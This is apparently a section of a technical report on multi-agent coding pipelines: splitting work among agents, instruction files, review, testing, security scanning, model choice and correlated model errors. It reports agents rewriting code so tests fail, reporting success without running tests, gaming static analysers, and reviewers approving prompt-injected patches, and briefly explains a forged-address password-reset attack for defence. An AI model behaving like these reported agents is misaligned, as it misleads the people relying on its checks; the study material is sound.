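Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an influential argument against dividing work among agents. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a third agent has to combine them.

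Giving both agents the original request wouldn't be enough, because earlier messages and tool results also affect how an agent should interpret it. Even with that history, each agent would make choices the other couldn't see, such as a visual style. Yan concluded that agents should share their full histories as well as individual messages, and that every action contains implicit decisions that may conflict with another agent's. Yan's default was a single agent working in one continuous context, with a specially built model to compress the history of very long jobs.

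The argument is strongest against agents that write code in parallel, because in a sequence of stages the second agent can at least read what the first one built. Settling shared interfaces in advance also puts some implicit decisions in writing, and CodeTeam's scores fell when its interface descriptions weren't kept current. Passing on full histories brings back the long contexts and inherited assumptions that a fresh context is meant to avoid. Compressing those histories can lose the same kinds of instruction that disappeared in the experiments by Salle and colleagues.

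Cognition has since partly changed its position. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still advises against agents that write in parallel, but reports success when one agent writes and others review or advise. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each *pull request* (a proposed code change) that Devin writes, and about 58% of them are severe. The review agent works best when it shares no context with the coding agent beforehand. The coding agent then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which findings to act on. Cognition gives no figures for a reviewer that did share context, so its preference for a separate context rests on its own experience, and Song's results support it only partly.

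Cognition also lets a manager agent divide larger jobs among other Devins. Getting this to work took more effort than Cognition expected. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well and assumed that the other agents had the same information. Agents didn't pass on discoveries that affected another agent's task unless Cognition worked to make them. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists keeping shared information consistent between agents as an open problem.

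### Documentation as input for later agents

The documentation stage comes last in the password-reset pipeline, but its output is among the first things the next agent reads. Most projects that use coding agents keep an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that records commands, the layout of the code and the rules of the project. The harness loads this file at the start of every session, so a mistake in it can affect every later task.

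In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 3,602 such files against the code of 3,346 open-source projects. Only about 2.2% of the 41,090 file and folder references were wrong, compared with 3.5% in READMEs, which introduce projects to human readers. When a code change made a reference outdated, developers or their agents fixed it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit. The references left unfixed had been wrong for a median of 59 days. Ghimire and Damian followed most references for less than two months, so the long-term error rate could be higher.

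Rules about which parts of the code may use other parts were less reliable. Of 184 rules, 33 (18%) were already false when they were written, mostly because older code broke them. One file told agents not to use a certain library because the team was "actively removing" it, but the code still used it in 132 places. Such a rule describes the code the team wants, so an agent that sees both the rule and the existing code gets conflicting signals.

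Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what agents do when an instruction file conflicts with the existing code. They built 40 small projects in which the file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

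Xu and Wu attribute this to harnesses presenting the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority as a defence against *prompt injection*, which is text planted in material an agent reads in order to redirect it. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instructions giving existing code precedence over documentation, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices and all the tests passed.

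That sentence suits a project whose file is out of date. Where the file is right and the code is old, as with the library the team was removing, it could lead an agent to keep copying a pattern the team wants to end. A documentation agent can reduce the ambiguity by labelling each line as a description of the current code, a rule, or a goal the code hasn't reached.

Some outdated instructions waste effort without damaging the result. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) ran two models 732 times on 22 bug-fixing tasks, with three real outdated instructions left as they were, corrected or deleted. One was a test command for a folder that had moved. Agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests, often while the system reported success. The agents nearly always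 recovered and fixed the bug, though Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls per run. No agent corrected the instruction file, so the next one would face the same problem. Deleting the command didn't save Sonnet any calls, because it then had to work out how to run the tests.

### Keeping documents short and checkable

The studies that Ghimire and Damian review disagree about whether instruction files help. In one, the files reduced running time and output, but others found that they raised costs and improved task success little or not at all. General overviews of a project didn't help in one experiment, while another found that prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", were the most useful rules. This suggests documenting prohibitions, reasons for decisions, and commands that are hard to guess, since an agent can't easily learn these from the code.

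Software can catch some outdated documents. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a large project in which outdated specifications led agents, at least twice, to write code that conflicted with recent changes. Its tool compares recent commits with a list of the files each specification covers, and warns the agent at the start of a session if the code has changed but the specification hasn't. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining these files like configuration, and gives the example of a document that stores a *hash*, a short fingerprint of its source that no longer matches once the source changes. Both methods show that a document may be out of date, but someone still has to decide whether its claims are true.

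A test can check whether a claim in the notes is true. Once the development agent fixes the password reset, the documentation agent could write "A password reset logs out all other devices" and name the test that logs in on two devices and confirms it. If a later change breaks that behaviour, the test will fail, and whoever investigates will know which line of the notes to correct.

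## Review, testing and security: checking work independently

The review, testing and security stages check the whole change, whereas a named test can settle one claim in the maintenance notes. Each stage can find faults that the other two would probably miss.

### What each stage can find

The review agent reads the change, compares it with the specification and judges the design. It can notice that a requirement has no code, or that the thirty-minute limit appears in three files, so a later update could miss one. It doesn't run the program, so it can only predict what the program will do.

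The testing stage runs the program and compares the result with the expected one. A *unit test* checks one small piece of code, such as the function that checks a token. An *end-to-end test* goes through the whole feature as a customer would. A passing test is strong evidence that the program works in the case tested, but only weak evidence that it works in other cases.

The security agent looks for behaviour that someone could exploit, including behaviour the specification doesn't cover. It uses a *static analyser*, or scanner, to search code for known dangerous patterns without running it. Fuzz testing can reveal inputs that make the program crash or hang. The agent can also read the code as an attacker would and then try any attack it finds.

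| Check | Fault it could find in the password reset | Fault it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review | No code logs out the customer's other devices | The database cuts off the last character of each token |
| Testing | A used link works a second time | The same rule appears in three files |
| Scanner | The code puts a visitor's text straight into a database command | The page shows one customer's details to another |
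| Fuzz testing | A very long email address crashes the page | Links never expire |
| Security review by a model | A stranger can change where the emailed link leads | A flaw in a library the agent didn't read |

### A fault that passes its tests

The code needs the shop's web address to build the emailed link. Suppose the development agent takes the address from the visitor's request, because browsers include the name of the site they are contacting. Every test passes, since every test request contains the real shop's address. The link arrives, works once and expires after thirty minutes.

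An attacker can request a password reset for a customer's account and put the name of their own site in that part of the request. The shop then sends the customer a genuine email with a link that leads to the attacker's site and carries a valid token. If the customer clicks the link, the attacker receives the token and can set a new password.

A reviewer who only compares the code with the specification has no reason to object, because the specification doesn't say where the address should come from. A security agent that lists everything a stranger can control in the request would have reason to try a false name, and one attempt would expose the fault. The development agent can fix it by making the code read the address from the shop's settings. The forged request should then be added to the test suite so that a later change can't bring the fault back unnoticed.

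Even current models often write code that works but isn't secure. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, ran leading models on SusVibes, a benchmark of coding tasks in real projects. Each model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests.

### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

The specification requires a reset to log the customer out on their other devices. Suppose the shop also has a phone app, but the development agent takes "devices" to mean only web browsers. It writes code that ends browser sessions, and a test that logs in on two browsers. The test passes, but someone who has stolen the customer's phone stays logged in to the app. If the same agent writes ten more tests, it will probably make the same assumption in those too.

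An agent that has just finished some code may also write tests that describe what the code does, bugs included. Writing the tests first prevents this, because the expected results then have to come from the specification. It doesn't help with "devices", because the agent misunderstood the specification itself.

A separate test agent that reads the specification, but not the code or its author's notes, might interpret the word differently. A test would then fail, and someone would check the sentence. This works only if the two agents make different mistakes, and even different models share some errors. A criterion that names the phone app would be a better safeguard.

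### FlowGen: removing testing or review

*SOEN-101* (Lin, Kim and Chen, 2024) measured how much testing and review contributed to FlowGen, a simulated software team whose agents played a requirements engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester. One version tested after coding and another wrote the tests first. A third also held team meetings, led by an extra agent. In all three, the tester designed its tests from the requirements and design documents, and the developer received a report of any failures.

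The researchers removed one activity at a time and counted the short programming problems that FlowGen solved, using two sets of problems called HumanEval and MBPP:

| Problems and process | Full process | Without testing | Without code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, tests after code | 69.5% | 30.5% | 67.1% |
| HumanEval, tests before code | 69.8% | 57.9% | 69.3% |
| HumanEval, with meetings | 75.2% | 61.0% | 73.2% |
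| MBPP, tests after code | 76.4% | 52.7% | 76.8% |
| MBPP, tests before code | 76.8% | 59.5% | 77.8% |
| MBPP, with meetings | 82.5% | 56.0% | 82.7% |

Removing testing cut the score by between 17.0% and 56.1% of its original value. Removing code review changed it by at most 3.5%, and scores on MBPP rose slightly. Without review, however, the code contained 14.5% to 27.3% less error handling, which these scores don't measure.

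Testing adds less to a simple process than the table suggests. FlowGen ran on GPT-3.5, which solved 64.4% of HumanEval and 77.5% of MBPP when Lin and colleagues gave it the problems directly. Without testing, all three versions of FlowGen did worse on both sets. Testing must therefore have been partly repairing faults that the pipeline itself had introduced.

There is also little sign that the order mattered. With the full process, writing tests first scored within half a point of writing them afterwards. The model is old and the problems are small, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents. However, the large effect of testing is consistent with the CodeTeam experiment, in which removing testing and repair hurt results the most.

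### Weak tests in the reliability study

Shafique and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten Linux programs in C. These programs are a harder case for agent-written tests because some are more than ten thousand lines long. Before any code was written, an agent turned each program's manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests. Once the code passed, a fresh agent audited it against the manual and another looked for security faults.

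The researchers then applied two kinds of fuzz testing to these programs and to the human-written originals. The classic kind used 4,280 random test cases. The other used AFL++, a tool that tracks which parts of a program each input reaches and varies the inputs that reach new parts. The pipeline's agents weren't allowed to use fuzz testing, which kept it independent as a final measure.

Fuzz testing exposed 24 distinct failures, 19 in the human-written programs and 5 in the agent-written ones. Four of the five also affected the human-written version of the same program, and three of those came from libraries that both versions used. The fifth came from a slow algorithm in an indexing program, which took more than ten minutes to process a 2.6-megabyte file with no line breaks.

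These results cover crashes and hangs, but the agents' tests were weak at catching a different fault, where a program silently ignores an instruction. The agent-written version of `less`, which displays text one screen at a time, accepted eleven options that had no effect. It passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests and four audits, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The new `make`, a tool for building other software, passed all its agent-written tests and more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the missing features by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages. Fixing them took about another week.

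These agents had written their tests first, so writing tests first doesn't by itself make them strong. Shafique and colleagues suggest a separate review of the tests, to distinguish those that check an effect from those that only check that a command runs. For the password reset, a weak test checks for the message "Your password has been changed". A strong one logs in with the new password and confirms that the old one no longer works. Lin and colleagues mention *mutation testing* as another way to find better tests, which involves deliberately adding small faults to the code and counting how many the tests catch.

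The security audits were most useful when the agent built an input to test a suspected fault. While reading the code of `dash`, a program that runs typed commands, an agent noticed that the program could skip a step that cleared old data when it recovered from an error. The agent built an input that sent `dash` into an endless loop, then repaired the fault. An agent auditing a file-transfer program realised that a malicious server could send control codes to the user's terminal.

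But a single audit often found only one instance of a fault. In `less`, one round fixed a place where the program failed to close a file, the next found three more, and a later round found the last. An auditor that finds one fault should therefore search for the same pattern elsewhere.

### Self-evaluation bias

An agent that judges its own work may be biased in its favour, as well as sharing the misunderstandings behind it. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), a model judges the same action more favourably when the context implies that the model took it. In coding tasks, the effect was largest for incorrect code, where strict judgement matters most. The paper also cites evidence of a "self-correction blind spot", in which models corrected errors that came from someone else but missed identical errors in their own output. For a similar reason, Anthropic uses a separate agent for evaluation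 in one of its harnesses.

A fresh session removes the signs of authorship, but the reviewer may still like the author's style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested this by asking models to choose between two solutions without saying who wrote them. Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's code from the same pairs 63.4% and 64.2% of the time, so Claude favoured its own code.

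Much of this preference was for *docstrings*, short descriptions inside the code. When only one solution had a docstring, Claude chose that solution 84% of the time, and 76% of the time when it judged code by the other two models. A reviewer with this preference could choose a faulty program with a docstring over a correct one without.

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) lists other cues that can change a judgement of identical code, including a confident but flawed justification and a long note defending the work. Both are further reasons to withhold the author's explanation from the reviewer. Reviewers can also be too strict, as ExecuGraph's early reviewer was. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines "overcorrection" when models judge whether code meets its requirements.

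### A reviewer compared with more attempts

A reviewer agent uses extra model calls, which a developer could use for more attempts at the code instead. Kadam's work addresses this comparison, beginning with a systematic review of 628 studies, published between July 2021 and October 2026, of techniques for improving AI-written code. Few studies gave the technique and its baseline the same amount of computation, and only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve.

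For the second part, Kadam ran ten techniques on four models with equal numbers of model calls. In the reviewer technique, a coder wrote a program, a reviewer criticised it against a written list of criteria, and the coder revised it. The same model played both roles, but in separate contexts.

The main comparison was *best-of-n*, in which the model writes several programs independently. Software discards those that fail the task's example tests, then picks the remaining program with the best score from static analysers. Best-of-n selects by execution and fixed rules rather than by a reviewer's opinion.

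The table shows some of the results for the strongest and weakest of the four models. The reviewer and best-of-n each have a budget of four calls. In the last row, each call is a complete run of a coding agent.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | With reviewer | Best of four | gpt-oss-120b, one attempt | With reviewer | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines (lower is better) | 21.37 | 17.80 | 15.32 | 29.22 | 25.83 | 21.82 |
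| Complexity per function (lower is better) | 7.68 | 7.01 | 7.26 | 10.72 | 9.29 | 10.40 |
| Working and secure code, CWEval | 74.85% | 73.22% | 78.17% | 45.02% | 48.52% | 48.10% |
| Working and secure code, BaxBench | 58.54% | 60.57% | 60.50% | 26.38% | 28.34% | 34.01% |
| Repository tasks solved, DeepSWE | 75.17% | 76.55% | 71.88% | 17.96% | 17.94% | 19.68% |

Across the four models, the reviewer clearly improved 15 of 16 maintainability results and 7 of 16 security results compared with a single attempt, and clearly worsened none. Most of that advantage disappeared when the reviewer was compared with best-of-n on the same budget. Best-of-n was clearly better than the reviewer on 9 of the 16 maintainability results and worse on 3. On security, it was better on 7 and worse on none.

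Some of those measures favour best-of-n because they count the same kinds of issue that its software uses to choose a program. Kadam therefore gives more weight to four independent measures: complexity, a model judge's score, and the two security benchmarks in the table, which run tests or attacks. The reviewer was clearly better in 3 of 16 comparisons on these measures and clearly worse in 4, with no clear difference in the other 9. Human ratings of the two methods differed by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, well within the margin of error.

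The reviewer had no clear effect on whether programs were correct when the tasks were new to the model. On DeepSWE, where agents work in whole repositories, it raised the scores of 7 of the 13 models and lowered those of the other 6. The largest gain was 3.83 percentage points, less than the margin of error for any of the four main models.

Kadam gave each technique the same maximum number of calls, but the budgets weren't perfectly equal. Techniques with repeated feedback often stopped early and used only about 60% of the calls they were allowed, on average. A call to a reviewer can also be longer or shorter than a new attempt.

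More importantly, most of the tasks were short programs with explicit instructions. For such tasks, the experiment is good evidence for trying several attempts and running the tests before adding a reviewer that uses the same model. It is much weaker evidence about a reviewer that compares a large change with a specification or notices that the specification is wrong.

### Model opinions and scanners for secure code

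Sabir, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?*, more directly compared checks by models with checks by a scanner. They ran ten pipelines on two sets of prompts, SecLLMEval (112 prompts) and SecLLMHolmes (106). Some pipelines relied only on models to check code for flaws, by voting, debating or checking one another's answers. Others were *ensembles*, in which several models each wrote a version of the program and the static analyser CodeQL helped to select or repair one.

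| Pipeline | Secure on SecLLMEval | Secure on SecLLMHolmes |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no checks | about 48% | about 79% |
| Models vote on whether code is secure | 57.14% | 79.25% |
| Models debate | 68.75% | 78.30% |
| Models check one another | 70.54% | 79.25% |
| Several models write, CodeQL selects | 79.46% | 98.11% |
| Several models write, CodeQL selects, several models repair | 95.54% | 94.34% |

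Collaboration between models alone gained 8.9 to 22.3 percentage points on SecLLMEval but almost nothing on SecLLMHolmes. Ensembles that included CodeQL gained up to 47.3 points on SecLLMEval and 19.3 on SecLLMHolmes. The models correctly repaired about 70% of the flaws that CodeQL had flagged but did poorly when they had to detect flaws themselves, which likely explains why including CodeQL helped.

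However, this comparison also used CodeQL for the final evaluation, which gave an advantage to any pipeline that had used CodeQL to choose its code. The results also depended on the scanner. When Sabir and colleagues tested their best pipeline on 74 Python tasks, a simpler scanner called Bandit marked every result as secure, while CodeQL still found flaws in one or two. Their score also didn't require the program to work. The models were old, ranging from small open-weight models to GPT-4o, so current models may detect more.

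Kadam's results confirm that a clean scan can be misleading. Of 29 techniques designed to improve security, 23 led to fewer warnings than best-of-n from a rule-based detector, but only 6 produced a larger share of programs that both worked and were secure. Agents that repeatedly revised their code to satisfy static analysers removed more than 60% of the reported issues, but a model judge rated their code less maintainable than best-of-n's on all four models. A scanner is useful for finding places to investigate, but a clean scan shouldn't be the only evidence that a security fault is gone.

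### EviRepair: checking a diagnosis and a repair

*EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined model opinions with execution. The system receives a description of a security flaw and the project's code, and must repair the flaw without breaking anything else. It first diagnoses the flaw, then repairs it.

Three agents diagnose the flaw in separate contexts. One traces how an attacker's input reaches the dangerous operation. Another writes a program that triggers the flaw. The third lists the inputs that the repair must block and the legitimate uses it must preserve. A reviewer, which must follow the rule that "agreement among agents is not evidence", then reruns the trigger program and checks that all the findings concern the same flaw.

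In the repair stage, a coordinating agent turns the diagnosis into a list of cases with expected results. Another agent writes the repair and runs every case. The final reviewer sees the diagnosis, the results and the code change, but not the repairing agent's reasoning. The reviewer can reject a repair that passes every case, because the system wrote the cases itself.

Shi and colleagues tested reduced versions on 230 known vulnerabilities, using the model GLM-5.2 and hidden tests that the agents couldn't see:

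| Version | Vulnerabilities resolved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 73.04% |
| One agent for diagnosis | 69.13% |
| One agent for repair | 67.83% |
| One agent for everything | 60.87% |

Reducing both stages lowered performance by 12.17 percentage points, more than the two separate losses combined. Shi and colleagues suggest that each stage can catch errors the other misses. The differences for a single stage are small, at 9 and 12 vulnerabilities, and the researchers give no margin of error. Each reduced version also replaced a whole group of agents, so the experiment doesn't isolate the reviewers' effect.

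The choice of harness also mattered. The single agent scored the same as OpenCode, an existing coding harness, while Codex, also a single agent using the same model, resolved 67.39%. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model on this benchmark, the full system's lead over OpenCode shrank to 1.30 points.

Running code helps only when the test environment allows the fault to appear. EviRepair had no advantage on flaws that let an attacker make a server send requests to other machines. Shi and colleagues think this was because the sandbox blocked network access, so the agents couldn't observe those requests.

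### Execution and opinion

The checks in these stages provide different kinds of evidence:

| Check | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and end-to-end tests | Execution | The expected result may be wrong or too easy to meet |
| Real use, such as building Linux with `make` | Execution | It is slow, and covers only the uses someone tries |
| Fuzz testing | Execution | It usually misses wrong results that don't cause a crash or hang |
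| An attempted attack | Execution | A failed attempt doesn't rule out other attacks |
| Scanner | Fixed rules | It needs a rule for the fault, and agents can write code to satisfy the rules |
| Review of design or specification | Opinion | The reviewer may share the author's assumptions or prefer a certain style |
| Security review by a model | Opinion, until an input triggers the fault | It can miss faults or report ones that don't exist |

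When reviewers can check something by running the code, the result should determine whether work moves to the next stage. For example, a reviewer who believes that a link works twice can check by clicking it twice. Reviewers still need to judge questions that no test can settle, such as whether the design will be easy to change or whether thirty minutes is a sensible limit.

Even a test reflects someone's opinion of what the code should do. One benchmark problem used to evaluate FlowGen asked for a function that checks whether a dictionary is empty, but the benchmark's test supplied a different data type, so code that followed the instructions strictly failed. A failed test therefore shows a mismatch between the code and the test, and someone still has to find out which is wrong.

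### Sending work back without endless loops

A failed check should return the input, the expected and actual results, and the requirement involved, so that the next agent can reproduce the problem. EviRepair's first reviewer names the failed check, the conflicting evidence and whatever is missing. Only the agents responsible for the failed part run again, and the findings that passed are kept, so one mistake doesn't require repeating the whole stage.

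Where work goes after a review depends on the fault found. In the study by Shafique and colleagues, after an audit against the manual, the program could be accepted or sent back to the coding agent, or an ambiguity in the manual could be referred to the human operator. Referring ambiguities to the operator prevents two agents from repeatedly changing the code to suit different readings of the same sentence.

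Findings based on opinion need confirmation before anyone acts on them. One auditor of `grep`, a text-search program, decided that it should reject a negative limit on the number of results, and the coding agent made the change. The next auditor reread the manual, saw that a negative number meant "no limit", and had the change reversed. If the first auditor had been required to quote the relevant line of the manual, it might have noticed its mistake. When two reviews contradict each other, the dispute should go to a person instead of a third review.

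Repairs can also break things that worked before, so after each security repair, Shafique and colleagues sent the program back through the audit against the manual before the next security audit. The cycle ended when no serious or moderate faults remained, or after 20 security audits. `make` needed 14 security rounds.

Other systems set tighter limits. FlowGen allowed three rounds of repair and then restarted the whole process, which risks repeating the same failure if the requirement or the test is wrong. EviRepair stopped when its budget ran out. A suitable limit depends partly on the possible damage, and Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) recommends setting the depth of review in the same way. Work that reaches the limit should never count as passing. It should go to a human reviewer with the failed case and a short record of the attempted repairs, because reviewers have limited time.

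For the password reset, the security agent would send the development agent the forged request that produced a link to the attacker's site. The development agent would change the code, and then the whole test suite and the review would run again. If the forged request still succeeded after three attempted repairs, the owner would receive the request and the three attempts, and the feature would stay off the live site.

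## Which model does which job

A pipeline can run every stage on one model or use different models for different stages. Mixing models can save money, since a cheap model can sort error messages while an expensive one writes the code. It can also make review more independent, because a reviewer built on a different model might catch mistakes that the coding model tends to miss. These aims can conflict, because the cheapest way to add a different reviewer is often to pick a weaker model, which misses more mistakes.

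### SPOQ

*SPOQ* (Specialist Orchestrated Queuing; Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) describes a pipeline with four stages: planning, plan validation, execution, and code validation.

In planning, a person and a model divide a goal into tasks of one to four hours. Each task lists the files an agent may change, the acceptance criteria and the tasks it depends on. Software then sorts the tasks into *waves*. Tasks in the same wave don't depend on one another, so agents can do them at the same time. In the password-reset example, the database table for tokens and the text of the email could be in the first wave, and the page that needs both would be in the next.

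Before any agent starts work, the plan gets ten scores out of 100, for qualities such as whether the tasks cover every success criterion. The average must reach 95 and no score may fall below 90. One badly specified task is enough to fail the whole plan. Finished code also gets ten scores and needs an average of 95, but individual scores can be as low as 80. Carbowitz and Kumar are stricter about plans because an agent can redo one failed task, whereas a flawed plan can spoil several. The scores rely on a model's judgement, and the researchers haven't tested how consistent they are.

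SPOQ uses three Anthropic models. Claude Opus, the most expensive, carries out the tasks. Claude Sonnet reviews each finished task and returns at most 20 lines of corrections. If the software fails to build after a wave of tasks, Claude Haiku, the cheapest, reads the errors and identifies the tasks that probably caused them. Using cheaper models for these checks saves money, but Sonnet's review adds little independence because Sonnet is weaker than Opus and comes from the same developer.

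The person drafts the plan using the model's suggestions, reviews it alongside the automatic scores, and can overrule a score by giving a reason. Agents can stop during execution to ask about an unclear requirement.

Carbowitz and Kumar tested validation and human planning in separate experiments on the same four software tasks:

| Experiment | Version | Defects per task | Tests passed | Rounds of rework |
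|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | None | 0.34 | 91.25% | 3.75 |
| Validation | Code only | 0.29 | 95.00% | 1.75 |
| Validation | Plan and code | 0.20 | 99.75% | 1.00 |
| Human planning | No person | 0.47 | 96.50% | 1.00 |
| Human planning | A person reviews and refines the plan | 0.03 | 99.75% | 2.50 |

Human planning had the largest effect on defects, but that version also received more correction (about 104 changed lines, compared with 6). The two experiments are hard to reconcile. The unattended pipeline left 0.47 defects per task in one experiment, more than the version with no validation left in the other. In the validation experiment, Carbowitz and Kumar interpret a rise in reported security issues as better detection, but in the human-planning experiment they interpret a fall as safer code. The results support checking plans early, but four tasks are too few to estimate the size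 of the benefit reliably.

Simulated tasks that only waited ran up to 14.3 times as fast in waves as one by one. With real model calls on a server that could handle two at once, waves were 1.4 times as fast. No experiment compared the mix of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku with using one model in every role, so the savings from the mix are only estimated.

### Where a cheap model costs most

Carbowitz and Kumar compared two models as planners. Without SPOQ's planning method, Claude's plans covered 93.0% of the requirements, while plans by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that ran on a single graphics card, covered 56.2%. SPOQ's method raised Qwen's coverage to 91.2%, so a good procedure can make up for much of a planner's weakness. Coverage matters because a requirement missing from the plan never becomes a task, as happened with logging out other devices in the password reset. The Qwen figures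 come from one run per task.

A weak model does far less damage when its job is formatting. If it indents a line wrongly, a formatting program can correct the line in a fraction of a second, and no other task depends on the mistake.

A cheaper planner can cost more overall if it produces more bad plans. Carbowitz and Kumar estimate that a typical Opus task costs $1.95. Suppose a cheaper planner saves $1 on the password reset, and a bad plan means redoing all four development tasks, at a cost of $7.80. The saving disappears once the cheaper planner raises the chance of a bad plan by about 13 percentage points, even before counting the owner's time.

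The difficulty of a job is therefore only part of the decision. It also matters how far a mistake would spread and how easily a later check would catch it:

| Job | Effect of a mistake | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and plan | Every later stage builds on it | The strongest model, with a person |
| Code that several tasks share | Other agents have to change their work | A strong model |
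| Small task with good tests | A test fails and the agent tries again | A cheaper model |
| Security review | A fault reaches customers | A strong model |
| Sorting build errors | An agent investigates the wrong task first | A cheap model |
| Formatting | Software corrects it | A formatting program, with no model |

Screening an agent's commands can look like routine work too, but a single miss there could destroy data.

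### How shared errors get past a reviewer

As an illustration, suppose an author model makes a mistake on 10% of tasks and a reviewer model misses 20% of those mistakes. Then 20 of every 1,000 tasks pass with an undetected error. If the two models have the same blind spots, so that the reviewer misses 60% of the mistakes, that number rises to 60.

The reviewer could look equally good in both cases if someone tested it on mistakes by other authors. What matters is the miss rate on this author's mistakes, which depends on how strongly the two models' errors are correlated. A correlation of 0 means that an error by one model says nothing about whether the other will make one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the chance that both are wrong:

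P(both wrong) = ab + r√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' error rates and *r* is the correlation. With error rates of 10% and 20%, a correlation of one third raises the result from 2% to 6%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations for 15 open-weight models judging whether claims were true. They used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The next table combines those correlations with invented error rates, for an author that is wrong 10% of the time:

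| Reviewer | Reviewer's error rate | Correlation | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared blind spots | 20% | 0 | 2.0% |
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| Different family, equally good | 20% | 0.26 | 5.1% |
| Different family, weaker | 30% | 0.26 | 6.6% |
| Same family, stronger | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

In this example, changing families helps a little, but the benefit disappears if the new reviewer is weaker. A stronger reviewer from the same family does better than either. The measured results are similar. In pairs from the same family, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% in pairs from different families. With another type of classifier, the rates were 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the developer is a poor guide to which pair will work well.

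### Correlated errors in answers and in code

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be less useful as independent checks on one another.

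Adding more reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

The pattern seen with multiple-choice questions also appears in software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested programs that five agent systems wrote in three languages from one specification for a missile-defence decision. The 48 programs that passed an entry test then ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Agents from different developers often made the same geometric mistake of using the circle that passes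 through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues also let every group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Voting removed most of the mistakes that only one program made and left those that several programs shared.

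*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Groups of programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a reviewer most needs to catch them.

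Nogueira and colleagues compared a direct request with requests for step-by-step reasoning and for an unconventional solution, and found that changing the prompt made almost no difference to the overlap. They didn't test personas, but the result is a reason to doubt that calling one copy of a model "architect" and another "reviewer" gives them different blind spots.

### Models favouring their own work

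Besides any shared errors, models are more lenient towards their own code when it appears in the conversation as their earlier work. In one setting in *Self-Attribution Bias*, this made them five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a prompt injection. Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the bias. Reviewing the code in a fresh session therefore avoids this problem without a second model.

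The bias is strongest when a model judges something it has just produced, so tests on other people's code can miss it. A team that tests a reviewer on a fixed set of old patches may overestimate how well the reviewer will judge patches it wrote itself.

*Style, Not Self* found that Claude Haiku's preference for its own programs over DeepSeek's depended on style. The preference disappeared when comments and docstrings were removed and names and formatting were standardised. This was the only clear case of self-preference among the four pairs tested, and most of the models were small or fast versions. The models were also poor at recognising their own code, scoring between 49% and 58% when asked whether they had written a single program, where guessing gives 50%. Removing comments is an easy precaution when a model has to choose between two programs, but a reviewer needs comments to judge whether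 people will understand the code.

Neither precaution removes shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct.

### A reviewer from another developer

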